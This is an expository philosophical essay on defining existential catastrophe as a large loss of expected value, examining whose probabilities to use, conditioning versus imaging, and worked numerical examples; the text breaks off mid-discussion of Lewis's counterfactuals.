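# The expected-value definition of existential catastrophe: whose probabilities, which event, and when

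## The definition and its parts

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that ruins humanity's long-term future, and an existential risk is the risk that such an event will occur. Extinction is the clearest example. Philosophers who write on the subject also want the term to cover events that people survive but that leave them with a far poorer future than they might have had, such as a nuclear war after which civilisation never re-emerges or a global dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow. It is harder than it looks to say what these events have in common with extinction. One proposal defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, where expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability.

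Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) proposed this definition in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a four-page report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Greaves (2023) examined it in much more detail in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, a working paper published in *The Monist* in 2024. Most of the difficulty with the definition comes from the probabilities used to calculate expected value. Two people can agree about which futures would be good and which bad, and still disagree about whether an event was an existential catastrophe, because they assign different probabilities or mean different things by "probability".

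### From lost potential to lost expected value

Earlier definitions relied on the idea of potential. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life "or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", and his 2013 revision stayed close to that wording. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) gives the shortest definition, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". It does not mention extinction separately because an extinct species has no potential left.

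Defining existential catastrophe by lost potential works better than defining it by extinction alone. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime that rules the earth for thousands of years, with no chance of escape, until a supervolcano ends agriculture and everyone dies. The eruption causes the extinction, but the worst damage came much earlier, when the regime took hold. A definition based on lost potential dates the catastrophe to that point.

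In their next case, Example B, a totalitarian regime takes control of the earth, and there is only a slight chance that humanity will ever escape. It seems wrong to deny that the takeover is an existential catastrophe, because the reasons for avoiding it are the same as the reasons for avoiding an inescapable one. But calling it one becomes very odd if humanity does escape, because then the loss of potential was not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord trace the problem to treating potential as something humanity either has or lacks, when the regime curtails it without eliminating it. Expected value can fall by any amount, so they use it instead of potential and define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of ...". The takeover then counts, because most of the expected value goes when the regime takes control. It still counts if humanity later escapes,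 because the escape is a separate event, a very large gain in expected value, which they suggest calling an existential eucatastrophe.

Greaves tests several more careful readings of "potential" that a defender of the term might offer. If humanity's potential is the value of the best future still possible, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow does not reduce it at all, because that future remains possible. Even extinction may not reduce it, since a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity. If potential is instead the value to expect if humanity follows the best course of action open to it, the definition excludes too much, because a lasting dictatorship is a catastrophe precisely because people will *not* follow that course. The remaining option is to let potential depend on how probable the better and worse futures are, and Greaves concludes that potential is then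 just expected value.

### Before and after the outcome is known

To find an expected value, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with holidays. Take a lottery that gives a 3/4 chance of a trip to Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of a trip to Amsterdam, and a traveller who prefers Cardiff. If Cardiff scores 1 and Amsterdam 0, the expected value of the lottery is

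3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

The figure of 3/4 measures the traveller's prospects before the draw. After the draw, the ticket turns out to have been worth either 1 or 0. Economists call the first assessment ex ante and the second ex post. Mongin and Pivato (2018), writing on welfare theory, place the dividing line at the moment when uncertainty is resolved.

The expected-value definition is ex ante, so whether an event counts as a catastrophe depends on the prospects it leaves. The takeover in Example B was therefore a catastrophe however things turn out. Greaves also regards an ex post definition, based on the value an event actually destroys, as reasonable, but it classifies near misses and small acts with terrible consequences differently.

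The ex ante approach does not require the use of expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four standing challenges to expected utility theory: infinite values, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. A reader persuaded by one of them may prefer another way to evaluate a set of prospects. Greaves advises such a reader to substitute the preferred measure wherever "expected value" appears, though the questions about probability remain.

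### Four parts and a formula

Greaves sets out several precise versions of the definition. They differ in detail but share a general shape. An event C is an existential catastrophe if and only if

**E[V] − E[V after C] > α(E[V] − E[V after X])**

Here E[V] is the expected value of the future as things stand, E[V after C] is the expected value once C is included in the calculation, and X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity. The left side is the loss in expected value from C. The bracket on the right is the loss from X, and α is the fraction of that loss that C must reach to count as an existential catastrophe. Applying the formula requires a value function, a probability function, an operation by which C changes the probabilities, and a threshold set relative to the loss from extinction.

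The value function V assigns a number to each possible world, meaning a complete history of how things might go. Cotton-Barratt and Ord understand value broadly, as whatever we care about and want in the world, so the definition does not presuppose utilitarianism or any other particular ethical theory. People with different values will sometimes disagree about which events qualify, but V stays fixed for any one evaluator, the person or group making the judgement. An event cannot alter how good or bad a complete history is. When a dictatorship seizes power, the histories that contain it become more probable but no worse. Greaves concludes that an event can change expected value only by changing the probabilities. Once V is in place, therefore, every puzzle about the definition comes from one of the other three parts.

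The probability function assigns a probability to each history. The definition does not specify whose probabilities these are, or whether they are anyone's.

Another part of the definition is the operation, which the formula expresses only with the word "after". On one reading, C happens, the probabilities change over time as a result, and one compares the earlier set with the later. On another, one takes the present probabilities and works out what they become on the supposition that C occurs, whether or not it does. Two ways to suppose this are conditioning, which treats C as news, and counterfactual imaging, which imagines C being brought about. For example, a falling barometer is good evidence of a storm, so someone who conditions on the fall should raise the probability of a storm. Someone who uses imaging, and pictures pushing the needle down by hand, should leave that probability unchanged.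 The two methods can therefore lead to opposite verdicts on the same event.

The threshold α is vague. Greaves suggests 90% and adds that 50% would also be reasonable. Greaves does not count this vagueness as a defect, since the notion of an existential catastrophe is equally vague.

### Why a fraction needs a baseline

The definition needs extinction, X, as a fixed point to measure from, because scales of value of this kind have no natural zero. Without X, it would ask whether C removes a large fraction of E[V], and the answer would depend on where the zero was placed. In the holiday example, the traveller could just as well score Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, which makes the lottery worth 4. The lottery is then worth four fifths as much as Cardiff instead of three quarters, though the traveller's preferences haven't changed. The ratio between distances stays the same, since the lottery lies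 three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on both scales. Both sides of the definition's formula are differences, so moving the zero changes neither side, and changing the unit multiplies both by the same factor.

The baseline also excludes value that does not depend on humanity's survival. For example, the pleasure of aliens whom nobody will ever meet counts in both E[V] and E[V after X], so the subtraction removes it. "Humanity" is shorthand for intelligent and sentient life that originates on Earth, so the evolution of our descendants into another species is no loss in itself. The extinction in X is painless so that the baseline reflects the absence of a future and not the suffering of the last generation.

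All of this assumes that extinction would be very bad, as Greaves acknowledges. Some views in population ethics, some that give great weight to suffering, and some about how humans treat other animals imply that it would not be. Someone who expects the future to be worse than no future needs a different benchmark, because the bracket on the right of the formula is then negative. An event that changes nothing involves a loss of zero, which is greater than a negative number, so every such event would qualify as an existential catastrophe.

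### One set of numbers

To compare cases, let a future in which humanity recovers from its troubles and flourishes be worth 100, a permanent dictatorship 10, and extinction 0. Let α be 0.5. Because extinction is worth 0, the right side of the formula is half of E[V], so an event is an existential catastrophe when it removes more than half of the expected value.

In Example B, suppose that before the takeover the probability of flourishing is 90% and the probability of permanent dictatorship is 10%. Expected value is then 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91. After the regime takes power, the chance of ever removing it is 1%, so expected value falls to 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9. The loss is 80.1, or 88% of the initial expected value, which is well over the threshold. With these starting probabilities, any chance of escape below about 39% is "slight" enough for the takeover to count as a catastrophe.

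Whether the takeover counts depends on α. At 90%, Greaves's other figure, the loss would have to exceed 81.9, and the takeover would not count. No other dictatorship worth 10 would count either, even one with no chance of escape, because a fall from a certain 100 to a certain 10 is a loss of exactly 90%, and the loss must be greater than that. A lower threshold is therefore the natural choice for anyone who gives a permanent dictatorship this much value and still wants to call it an existential catastrophe.

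The baseline matters too. Adding 100 to every value moves only the zero of the scale, making flourishing worth 200, dictatorship 110 and extinction 100. Expected value then falls from 191 to 110.9, a drop of 42%, which is under the threshold. Measured from extinction, the loss is still 80.1 out of 91.

Three possible values are a drastic simplification, and would be contested as a picture of the real future. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue against the assumption that most outcomes are either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible. If they are right, there may be many events that would each destroy 30% or 40% of humanity's prospects, and a definition with a threshold of one half excludes all of them, however much they matter. This is a reason not to treat the threshold as the line between important and unimportant events, but it doesn't change the structure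 of the definition.

### Where the probabilities might come from

The 90% and the 1% in the example have no stated source, and the literature disagrees on where such probabilities should come from. Bostrom's 2002 paper uses the best current subjective estimate, while Cotton-Barratt and Ord say, in a single sentence, that they have objective probabilities in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three main concepts of probability, each of which could supply the probabilities in the definition.

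- **Credence** is a person's actual degree of belief, reasonable or not, as when somebody is unsure whether it will rain in Canberra this week but thinks it probably will.
- **Evidential probability** is the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim, whatever anyone believes, as when seismological and geological data make a major earthquake in California probable this decade.
- **Objective chance** is a probability that belongs to the world at a time and not to anyone's beliefs or evidence, such as the chance that a particular radium atom will decay within 10,000 years.

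## Subjective credences and the problem of bad news

The simplest way to supply the definition with probabilities is to take one person's credences and follow them over time. If the expected value that person assigns to humanity's future falls by more than the threshold fraction between Monday and Tuesday, whatever caused the drop was an existential catastrophe. This reading needs no theory of objective probability, and it uses the same credences people use to make decisions. But people's expectations can collapse when nothing in the world has changed except what they know.

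### The comet objection

Readers of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making, raised this problem in 2015, when Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report appeared there. One commenter observed that, for Christians, irrefutable proof that the story of Jesus was a hoax would count as an existential catastrophe. Someone replied that the proof would destroy no value, since Christians would only be revising how much value they expected. The response was that this works only if "expected value" covers some kinds of uncertainty and not others. For instance, it would have to reflect the actual probability that a comet is on course for Earth and ignore how much anyone knows about the comet. If it includes people's knowledge, then going from a low probability of impact to near-certainty "is itself a catastrophic event and should be avoided".

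On the earlier scale, flourishing is 100, extinction is 0 and the threshold is one half. Suppose people have a credence of 1% that a large comet is on course for Earth. An impact would kill everyone, and nobody could stop it. Their expected value is 0.99 × 100 = 99. Then astronomers discover that the comet is on course for Earth, and expected value falls to 0. If the definition uses subjective credences, the existential catastrophe occurs when astronomers make the discovery, even though the comet had been on the same course for centuries.

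### Errors in both directions

The comet discovery is a false positive, an event that the definition wrongly counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves gives another example, in which a dictatorship takes over and humanity learns only later that nobody can remove it. The later discovery is evidence that a catastrophe has already happened. Credences can also fall for no good reason. Greaves notes that a bad day or a tingle in the little finger might make somebody massively more pessimistic about the future. If an evaluator who starts with the probabilities from Example B wakes up gloomy and assigns only 30% to flourishing and 70% to permanent dictatorship, expected value drops from 91 to 37. That 59% loss is large enough for the definition to count the bad mood as an existential catastrophe.

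There are false negatives too, and the worst is extinction, which the definition was meant to cover above all. As Greaves points out, extinction does not make the evaluator more pessimistic, because there is no longer an evaluator. Before a sudden impact, people's expected value is 99. Afterwards nobody is left to have an expected value, so there is no second figure, not even 0, to subtract from the first.

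The two errors together produce stranger results. If the probabilities are subjective credences, a comet that strikes without warning is not an existential catastrophe. If astronomers see the same comet a year ahead, an existential catastrophe does occur, but on the day they see it, and the impact causes no further loss of expected value.

Choosing an evaluator who survives, such as an alien watching from a safe distance, does not solve the problem. If the comet comes as a surprise, the alien's expected value for humanity falls when it strikes. But if the alien finds the comet early, the expected value falls then, and the definition again counts the discovery as the catastrophe. A surviving evaluator may also fail to notice something terrible, as when a regime hides the fact that its power is permanent. Greaves concludes that the definition should use the probabilities on the supposition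 that the event occurs, rather than follow an evaluator's credences over time.

### Keeping expectations high by not looking

The comet objection ended with the words "should be avoided". Another commenter in the Cotton-Barratt and Ord thread pointed out that these words seem to imply that people should keep their expected value high by not looking into existential risks, if the goal is to prevent a collapse in expected value.

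This would be terrible advice, and for someone who updates by conditioning it rests on a mistake about what looking can be expected to do. Suppose the telescope is perfect. There is a 1% chance that it finds a comet, which would lower expected value to 0, and a 99% chance that it finds none, which would raise expected value to 100. The average of the two possible later values, weighted by their probabilities, is

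0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 100 = 99,

which is the expected value people had before they looked. The probable small gain of 1 exactly balances the improbable loss of 99.

The same holds for any two-outcome inquiry, whatever the numbers. Let N be some piece of news, and let the upright bar mean "given". Then

**E[V] = P(N) × E[V | N] + P(not N) × E[V | not N]**

The equation holds because every possible world either contains the news or doesn't, so averaging over each group and combining the results gives the average over all worlds. Yudkowsky derives the corresponding rule for probabilities in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, which is that the average of one's possible later probabilities for a claim must equal one's present probability. The rule also holds for expected value because expected value is a sum of probabilities multiplied by fixed values.

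Averaging also limits how likely a large change can be. In a 2023 essay on how beliefs should change over time, Carlsmith points out that nobody should be more than 50% confident that their credence in something will later double, or more than 10% confident that it will rise tenfold. Otherwise their average later credence would be higher than their present one.

A similar limit applies to bad news about the future, though it depends on how good the future looks now. If expected value is 99 and no future is worth more than 100, the chance of news that removes over half of that expected value must be less than 2%, because good news could add at most 1 to balance the loss. But someone who sees a 10% chance of flourishing, worth 100, and a 90% chance of extinction, worth 0, has an expected value of 10 and a 90% chance of losing all of it on learning the truth. They should expect bad news, but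 the average of their possible expected values after learning the truth, weighted by probability, is still 10.

### Trying to hear only good news

Perhaps people could look for evidence selectively, in a way more likely to turn up good news than bad. Greaves considers this for the discovery that a dictatorship is permanent, and suggests that we plausibly could not make that discovery less likely without also making good news about the dictatorship less likely. If so, counting the discovery as a catastrophe would be odd but would not lead anyone to waste resources on preventing it.

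Greaves cites Salow's *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, which argues that nobody can knowingly bias an inquiry towards the answer they want. Salow's main example is a person who wants evidence that they are popular, whether or not they are. If they talk only to friends and avoid harsh comments online, they know how they selected the evidence and have to allow for the selection. Jurors do this when they hear the prosecution. They know that the prosecutor will present only what looks incriminating, so a case about as strong as they expected should not move them much, and a weaker one should make them think the defendant is more likely to be innocent.

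Suppose, then, that people afraid of comets replace the perfect telescope with a poor one, which always shows a smudge if there is a comet and shows one 2% of the time if there isn't. The chance of a smudge is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 3%, and a smudge raises the probability of a comet to about 34%. Expected value then falls from 99 to about 66. This loss of a third is under the threshold, so the poor telescope can never produce an existential catastrophe. But it gives the all-clear 97% of the time instead of 99%, and the average expected value after looking is still 99. Greaves's point holds in this case, because people avoid the worst news only by accepting a lower chance of the best news.

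The choice of telescope does, however, change the chance that expected value will fall past the threshold, which is 1% with the perfect telescope and zero with the poor one. Salow notes in a footnote that this can happen when someone cares only about reaching a particular level of evidence. A person who wants at least 90% support for their own popularity, and doesn't mind how far below that they might otherwise end up, can stop inquiring as soon as the evidence passes 90%. This improves their chances of reaching 90% without biasing the inquiry, because the average level of support doesn't change.

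A definition with a threshold also makes it possible to lower the measured risk by avoiding information. On the credence reading, the perfect telescope creates an existential risk of 1%, and closing the observatory removes it. An impact without warning leaves no evaluator, so it doesn't count either, and the total risk from comets falls to zero. An agency that judged its success by this measure could therefore succeed completely by closing the observatory. The averaging property shows that avoiding the information doesn't raise expected value, so anyone who aims at expected value has no reason to do it. The credence reading still has a problem, because a measure of existential risk is supposed to be worth reducing.

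Salow's claim does not cover people who exploit their own irrationality, for instance by printing the case for a view in a clean font and the case against it in Comic Sans. It also does not cover people who will forget how they arranged the inquiry, or cases in which the decision to inquire is itself evidence about the answer. The first exception matters most here because credences need not be reasonable. Someone who knows that documentaries about asteroids make them despair for a week can foresee a fall in their expected value and prevent it by not watching them. For people like this, the average of their later expected values may well be lower than the present one. The averaging argument therefore works only for an evaluator who updates by conditioning and expects to keep doing so, and this requirement already departs from accepting whatever credences an evaluator has.

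Some philosophers think that even a careful reasoner can bias an inquiry. In *The Value of Biased Information*, Das describes someone who is 99% sure that a wall is both red and made of sandalwood. There is a 0.5% chance that it is white sandalwood under a red light, and a 0.5% chance that it is ordinary wood, painted red and smeared with sandalwood perfume. Suppose that someone who sees a red wall gains the fact that it is red as evidence, that smelling sandalwood works the same way, and that nobody can tell from the inside when a sense has been fooled. Then the person's credence that the wall is red sandalwood goes up whatever the wall is like. If it is red sandalwood, the credence rises to 100%. If the colour is a trick, the person still learns from the smell that the wall is sandalwood, which rules out ordinary wood and raises the credence to about 99.5%. The same happens if the smell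 is the trick, since the person still learns that the wall is red, which rules out white sandalwood.

Das concludes that it is sometimes rational to refuse free evidence. Salow considers similar cases and finds it absurd that anyone could reassure themselves in this way, so he rejects the view of evidence that permits it. In his view, people's evidence always settles what their evidence is. The dispute is hard to resolve, but it matters little in the telescope case, because the averaging property holds on either view as long as the astronomers can tell whether they have seen a comet.

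### What a free look is worth

So far, looking has been neither better nor worse than not looking, because nobody could do anything about the comet. Looking first becomes better once people can act on what they find. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) sets out the standard proof, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson, a Polish logician, had published a closely related argument in 1931.

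Good's theorem compares two plans. In the first, a person chooses the act with the highest expected value now. In the second, the person makes a free observation, updates by conditioning on the result, and then chooses the act with the highest expected value. The second plan is never worse in expectation, because the person can still choose the original act whatever the result. It is better whenever no single act would be best for every possible result.

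Suppose people can build a system to deflect comets. It would cost 2 units of the future's value and would work 40% of the time. With no telescope, the choice looks like this:

- If they don't build it, expected value is 0.99 × 100 = 99.
- If they build it, the future is worth 98 if there is no comet and 0.4 × 98 = 39.2 on average if there is one, so expected value is 0.99 × 98 + 0.01 × 39.2, or about 97.4.

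They should not build it. But looking first lets them build it only if they find a comet, which gives an expected value of 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 39.2, or about 99.4. The free look raises expected value by 0.4. Averaging still works as before, because 99.4 is their present expected value once they have decided to look and act on the result.

If they do find a comet, expected value falls from 99.4 to 39.2, a loss of 61%, so on the credence reading the discovery is still an existential catastrophe. But the comet was coming anyway, and without the discovery everyone would have died. The credence reading therefore classifies the discovery as a catastrophe even though it gave them a 40% chance of survival. One commenter in the Cotton-Barratt and Ord thread made much the same point, that if the comet really is on its way, finding out about it *raises* expected value.

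The theorem depends on several assumptions, which Skyrms illustrates with exceptions in *The Value of Knowledge*. One is that the observation does not change the thing observed. This fails in an Abbott and Costello film when Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks that it is dry by lighting it. The person must also be certain of updating by conditioning, which a prisoner about to be given a mind-altering worm cannot be, and of then choosing the best act, unlike a compulsive loser who reasons perfectly but picks the worst. The first assumption can also fail for real dangers, since research into how a pathogen might spread could help somebody to spread it. That may be a good reason not to do the research, but the reason is its effect on the world, not how depressing the findings would be.

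Good's theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good the news would be that one had performed them. The commenter who concluded that one shouldn't look into risks said the conclusion sounded like this theory. For an ordinary telescope, however, the theory doesn't imply that conclusion. Learning that astronomers *have looked* leaves the probability of a comet at 1%, so it isn't bad news. It would be bad news that they had found one, but finding one isn't an option anybody can choose.

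Skyrms's counterexample requires a more unusual setting. An experimenter who is good at predicting people's choices has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if they predicted that the player would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. A transparent box holds $1,000, and the player may take one box or both. Before the player chooses, the experimenter offers a free look inside the opaque box, and the predictions are just as accurate for people who receive this offer. A player who follows evidential decision theory knows that after looking they would take both boxes, whatever they saw, and that taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. So they refuse to look. The comet search would resemble this only if the decision to search were evidence that a comet was coming, for example because governments paid for searches only after a secret warning.

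### Judging the past with later information

One reply in the thread defends expected value against the comet objection while keeping the evaluator's point of view. It proposes that people assess past expected values using what they know now, not only what they knew then. After finding the comet, they recalculate the previous day's expected value as 0 instead of 99, because the comet was already on its way, so the discovery causes no loss.

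This gives the right answer about the discovery but the wrong answer about almost everything else. The totalitarian takeover in Example B lowered expected value from 91 to 10.9. After the takeover, people know that it has happened. If they use that information to recalculate the expected value of the day before, they get 10.9 for that day as well, so the takeover causes no loss either. The same is true of the comet's impact, even with an alien to judge it, because the alien now knows that the comet struck and must recalculate every earlier figure.

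With complete hindsight, the problem extends to every event. Someone who knows everything that ever happens gives probability 1 to the actual history and 0 to every other. The expected value of the future is then the value of that history both before and after any event, so the difference is always zero and no event is ever a catastrophe. Finding a loss requires comparing the actual history with the one that would have happened without the event. If an impact ends a future that would have been worth 100, the loss is 100.

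This comparison no longer averages over possible futures, which turns the expected-value definition into the ex post definition that Greaves formulates separately. In the 1% case where humanity escapes the regime in Example B and flourishes, the takeover was not an existential catastrophe, which is the verdict Cotton-Barratt and Ord wanted to avoid. People living under the regime would not know whether they had been through an existential catastrophe, because the chance that the takeover wasn't one is the same as the chance that the regime will be short-lived.

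A more careful version of the proposal would use later information only about matters that were already settled when the event occurred. On this version, discovering the comet is not a catastrophe, because the comet's course was settled before the telescope found it, but the takeover is one, because it was still uncertain the day before. However, this version needs an account of what was settled at a given time, regardless of what anybody knew, and the evaluator's credences cannot provide one. In the Cotton-Barratt and Ord thread, one of the report's authors explained that they had specified objective probabilities so that discoveries like that of the comet would not count as catastrophes. The author thought of these probabilities, roughly, as an average over the credences of many hypothetical observers, and allowed that versions of the definition using subjective probabilities might also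 be interesting.

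## Evidential probabilities, conditioning and imaging

Credences are a problem for the definition partly because they need not be reasonable. Evidential probabilities avoid this problem, since a bad mood is little or no evidence about the long-term future. But they do not solve the problem of the comet, because what is seen through a telescope is real evidence. That problem depends on the operation by which an event changes the probabilities, and most of what Greaves writes about evidential probability is about which operation to use.

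### Probabilities that depend on evidence

Greaves holds that there is a fact about what the evidential probability of a claim is, although limited creatures like us may find it hard to work out, much as a jury can misjudge how far the evidence in a trial points to guilt. An evaluator's probabilities at a given time depend on all the evidence the evaluator has then:

**P(claim) = p(claim | the evaluator's total evidence at the time)**

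Here p measures how strongly any body of evidence supports any claim, and it is the same for everyone. People with different evidence still have different probabilities, and none of them need be mistaken.

For most purposes, evidential probabilities are the credences that would be reasonable given the evidence. Greaves refers to Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) on whether the two match exactly. One reason to doubt that they do is that the axioms of probability give every mathematical theorem a probability of 1 on any evidence, while someone who hasn't seen the proof may reasonably be unsure.

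Philosophers also disagree about whether a body of evidence always supports exactly one set of probabilities. Suppose the evidence about a new regime permits any figure between 30% and 50% for the chance of escape. In Example B, the takeover counts as a catastrophe if that chance is below about 39%, so it would count on some permitted figures but not others. Greaves accepts that there may then be no determinate answer to whether the takeover is a catastrophe.

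### Secret lock-in

Another reading follows an evaluator's evidential probabilities over time, as the previous one did with credences. Greaves argues that this reading misses some existential catastrophes and counts some events that are not catastrophes. Her main example is a case called *Secret lock-in*.

Suppose a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for almost everyone. People organise a resistance and hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. Powerful AI has made the regime permanent, but only its inner core knows this. Everyone else may go on hoping for the rest of history, and reasonably so, because they have seen no evidence that the regime is permanent. Let D be the possible event that humanity discovers its permanence.

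Suppose the public's evidence after the takeover gives a probability of 10% that the regime is permanent. With a flourishing future worth 100 and a permanent dictatorship worth 10, expected value is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91. Even if it was 100 before the takeover, it has fallen by only 9%, so the takeover doesn't count as a catastrophe, although it ruined the future. If the discovery D happens a century later, expected value collapses then, and the discovery counts as the catastrophe instead. If D never happens, there is no existential catastrophe. Extinction doesn't count either, again because it leaves nobody with any evidence.

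Greaves concludes that evidential probabilities need an abstract operation instead of a change over time. The operation takes a set of probabilities and a proposition, and returns a new set in which the proposition has probability 1, so nobody has to notice or survive the event. Suppose the expected value is initially 91. Supposing that humanity goes extinct gives 0. Supposing that a permanent dictatorship takes over gives 10, a loss of 89%, if the description of the event includes its permanence. Both of these central cases therefore count as catastrophes.

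### Conditioning on the discovery

The simplest operation of this kind is conditioning, which treats the event as something learned. On the definition that uses it, an event C is an existential catastrophe, relative to an evaluator and a time, if and only if

**E[V] − E[V | C] > α(E[V] − E[V | X])**

where X is again immediate and painless extinction.

To apply this to D, suppose there is a 90% chance that people will find compelling evidence of permanence if the regime is permanent. If it isn't, there is still a 1% chance that they will find equally compelling evidence that happens to be misleading, such as an expert forgery. The probability of finding such evidence is then

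0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.099.

The regime is permanent in most of the cases where people find it, so the probability of permanence given D is 0.09 / 0.099, or about 91%. The expected value given D is about 0.09 × 100 + 0.91 × 10, or 18. This is 80% below the original 91, so D is an existential catastrophe.

Much less dramatic events would also count as existential catastrophes. With these numbers, expected value falls by more than half whenever the probability of permanence rises above about 61%. Any event more than about 14 times as likely under a permanent regime as under a temporary one would raise it that far, and a careless remark by a guard might be such an event. As Greaves points out, a definition that uses conditioning tends to count anything that is strong evidence of an existential catastrophe as an existential catastrophe itself.

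The verdict also depends on whose evidence one uses. The inner core already knows that the regime is permanent, so the expected value on its evidence is 10 and stays there when the public finds out. D is therefore a catastrophe relative to the public but not relative to the inner core. Greaves accepts that the definition is relative to an evaluator, and suggests that the evaluator might be the speaker or humanity as a whole.

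She doesn't think the verdict on D refutes the definition, because people plausibly can't prevent bad news selectively and so wouldn't waste resources trying. But she would prefer to be able to say that D is evidence of a catastrophe without being one.

A similar problem can affect the extinction baseline. Suppose humanity's sudden extinction would be evidence that intelligent life everywhere tends to die out early. Conditioning on X then lowers the expected value of alien civilisations as well as our own, so the subtraction no longer cancels out the aliens' value. Greaves conditions on X in this definition for consistency, but notes that doing so is arguably misguided for the same reason as conditioning on C.

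### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is a standard example in decision theory of a case where an event is evidence of a good outcome without helping to cause it. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, trace its introduction into philosophy to an essay Robert Nozick published in 1969. The problem is the choice from Skyrms's example without the free look. The player can take both boxes, or only the opaque one, which holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the player to take it alone. The transparent box always holds $1,000.

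Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Conditioning on each choice gives these expected winnings:

- Taking only the opaque box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- Taking both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

By this calculation, the player should take one box. But the choice can't change whether the money is already in the opaque box. If the player assigns probability m to the box being full, taking one box is worth m × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth m × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever m is.

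The first calculation follows evidential decision theory, and the second follows causal decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that the causal theory takes the dependence of outcomes on acts to be causal and not merely evidential. Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* describes the difference as one between improving the world and giving yourself good news about it.

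Lewis, in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, which reprints his 1981 paper on causal decision theory, compares the person who takes one box to an ostrich. He also shows that Newcomb's problem doesn't need a nearly perfect predictor. Suppose somebody can accept a small good, worth g, and may suffer a large evil they can't prevent, worth −e. Conditioning gives refusal the higher expected value whenever the probability of the evil given acceptance exceeds its probability given refusal by more than g/e. In Newcomb's problem g/e is 1/1,000, so a predictor who is right more than 50.05% of the time is enough.

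Greaves sees the same pattern in Secret lock-in as in Newcomb's problem. D is strong evidence that the regime is permanent but doesn't make it permanent, just as taking only one box is strong evidence that it is full but doesn't fill it. She therefore uses the operation that gives the two-box answer.

### Moving probability between worlds

Conditioning on D discards every possible world in which D doesn't happen and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. Imaging on D instead moves the probability of each world in which D doesn't happen to the worlds that would have come about if D had happened.

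In the original version, due to Lewis, all of a world's probability goes to the single closest world in which the event occurs. Peter Gärdenfors later allowed for several closest worlds, as *Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities* (2025) explains. Greaves also allows several, and shares out the probability according to the chance that each of them would have had of coming about. For a world w in which D happens, the new probability is

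**P_D(w) = P(w) + Σ P(v) × (the chance, in v, that w would come about if D happened)**

where the sum runs over all the worlds v in which D doesn't happen.

For Secret lock-in, we need only sort the worlds into four groups, by whether the regime is permanent and whether people find evidence that it is. In 1% of cases the regime is permanent but people find no evidence of it. If they had found some, the regime would still have been permanent, so this 1% moves to the group with a permanent regime and evidence of it. In 89.1% of cases the regime is temporary and people find no evidence that it is permanent. If they had found some, the regime would still have been temporary, because evidence of a lock-in doesn't cause one, so this 89.1% moves to the group with a temporary regime and misleading evidence.

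| | Before D | Conditioning on D | Imaging on D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent, people find evidence | 9% | 90.9% | 10% |
| Permanent, people find none | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Temporary, people find misleading evidence | 0.9% | 9.1% | 90% |
| Temporary, people find none | 89.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value | 91 | 18.2 | 91 |

The probability of permanence is still 10% after imaging, so expected value is still 91 and D causes no loss. Greaves therefore proposes a second definition, which has the same structure as the first but uses imaging for both C and X. She is inclined to prefer this definition, though she doesn't regard the argument for it as conclusive.

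Lewis has another way of calculating the causal answer. He divides the possibilities into dependency hypotheses, each a complete account of how the things a person cares about depend causally on what that person does. He conditions on the act within each hypothesis, then averages the results using the hypotheses' prior probabilities. In the case of D, the future is worth 10 if the regime is permanent and 100 if it isn't, and Lewis's method weights these values by 10% and 90%. Conditioning on D directly weights the same values by 91% and 9%, because it treats D as evidence about which hypothesis is true.

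Imaging gives the strange result that, with 90% probability, people have compelling but misleading evidence that the regime is permanent. Anyone who actually found this evidence should instead update by conditioning and become 91% confident that the regime is permanent. Imaging is a way to work out what effects a discovery would have, and someone who used it to form beliefs could never learn anything from a clue. Similarly, imagining that somebody pushes the barometer's needle down means imagining mostly fine days on which the barometer wrongly forecasts a storm.

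### Keeping the past fixed

A natural objection is that if people found compelling evidence of a lock-in, the regime probably *would* be permanent. Greaves agrees that this sounds right, but replies that it uses the wrong kind of conditional. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, illustrates the two kinds with a story. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help him.

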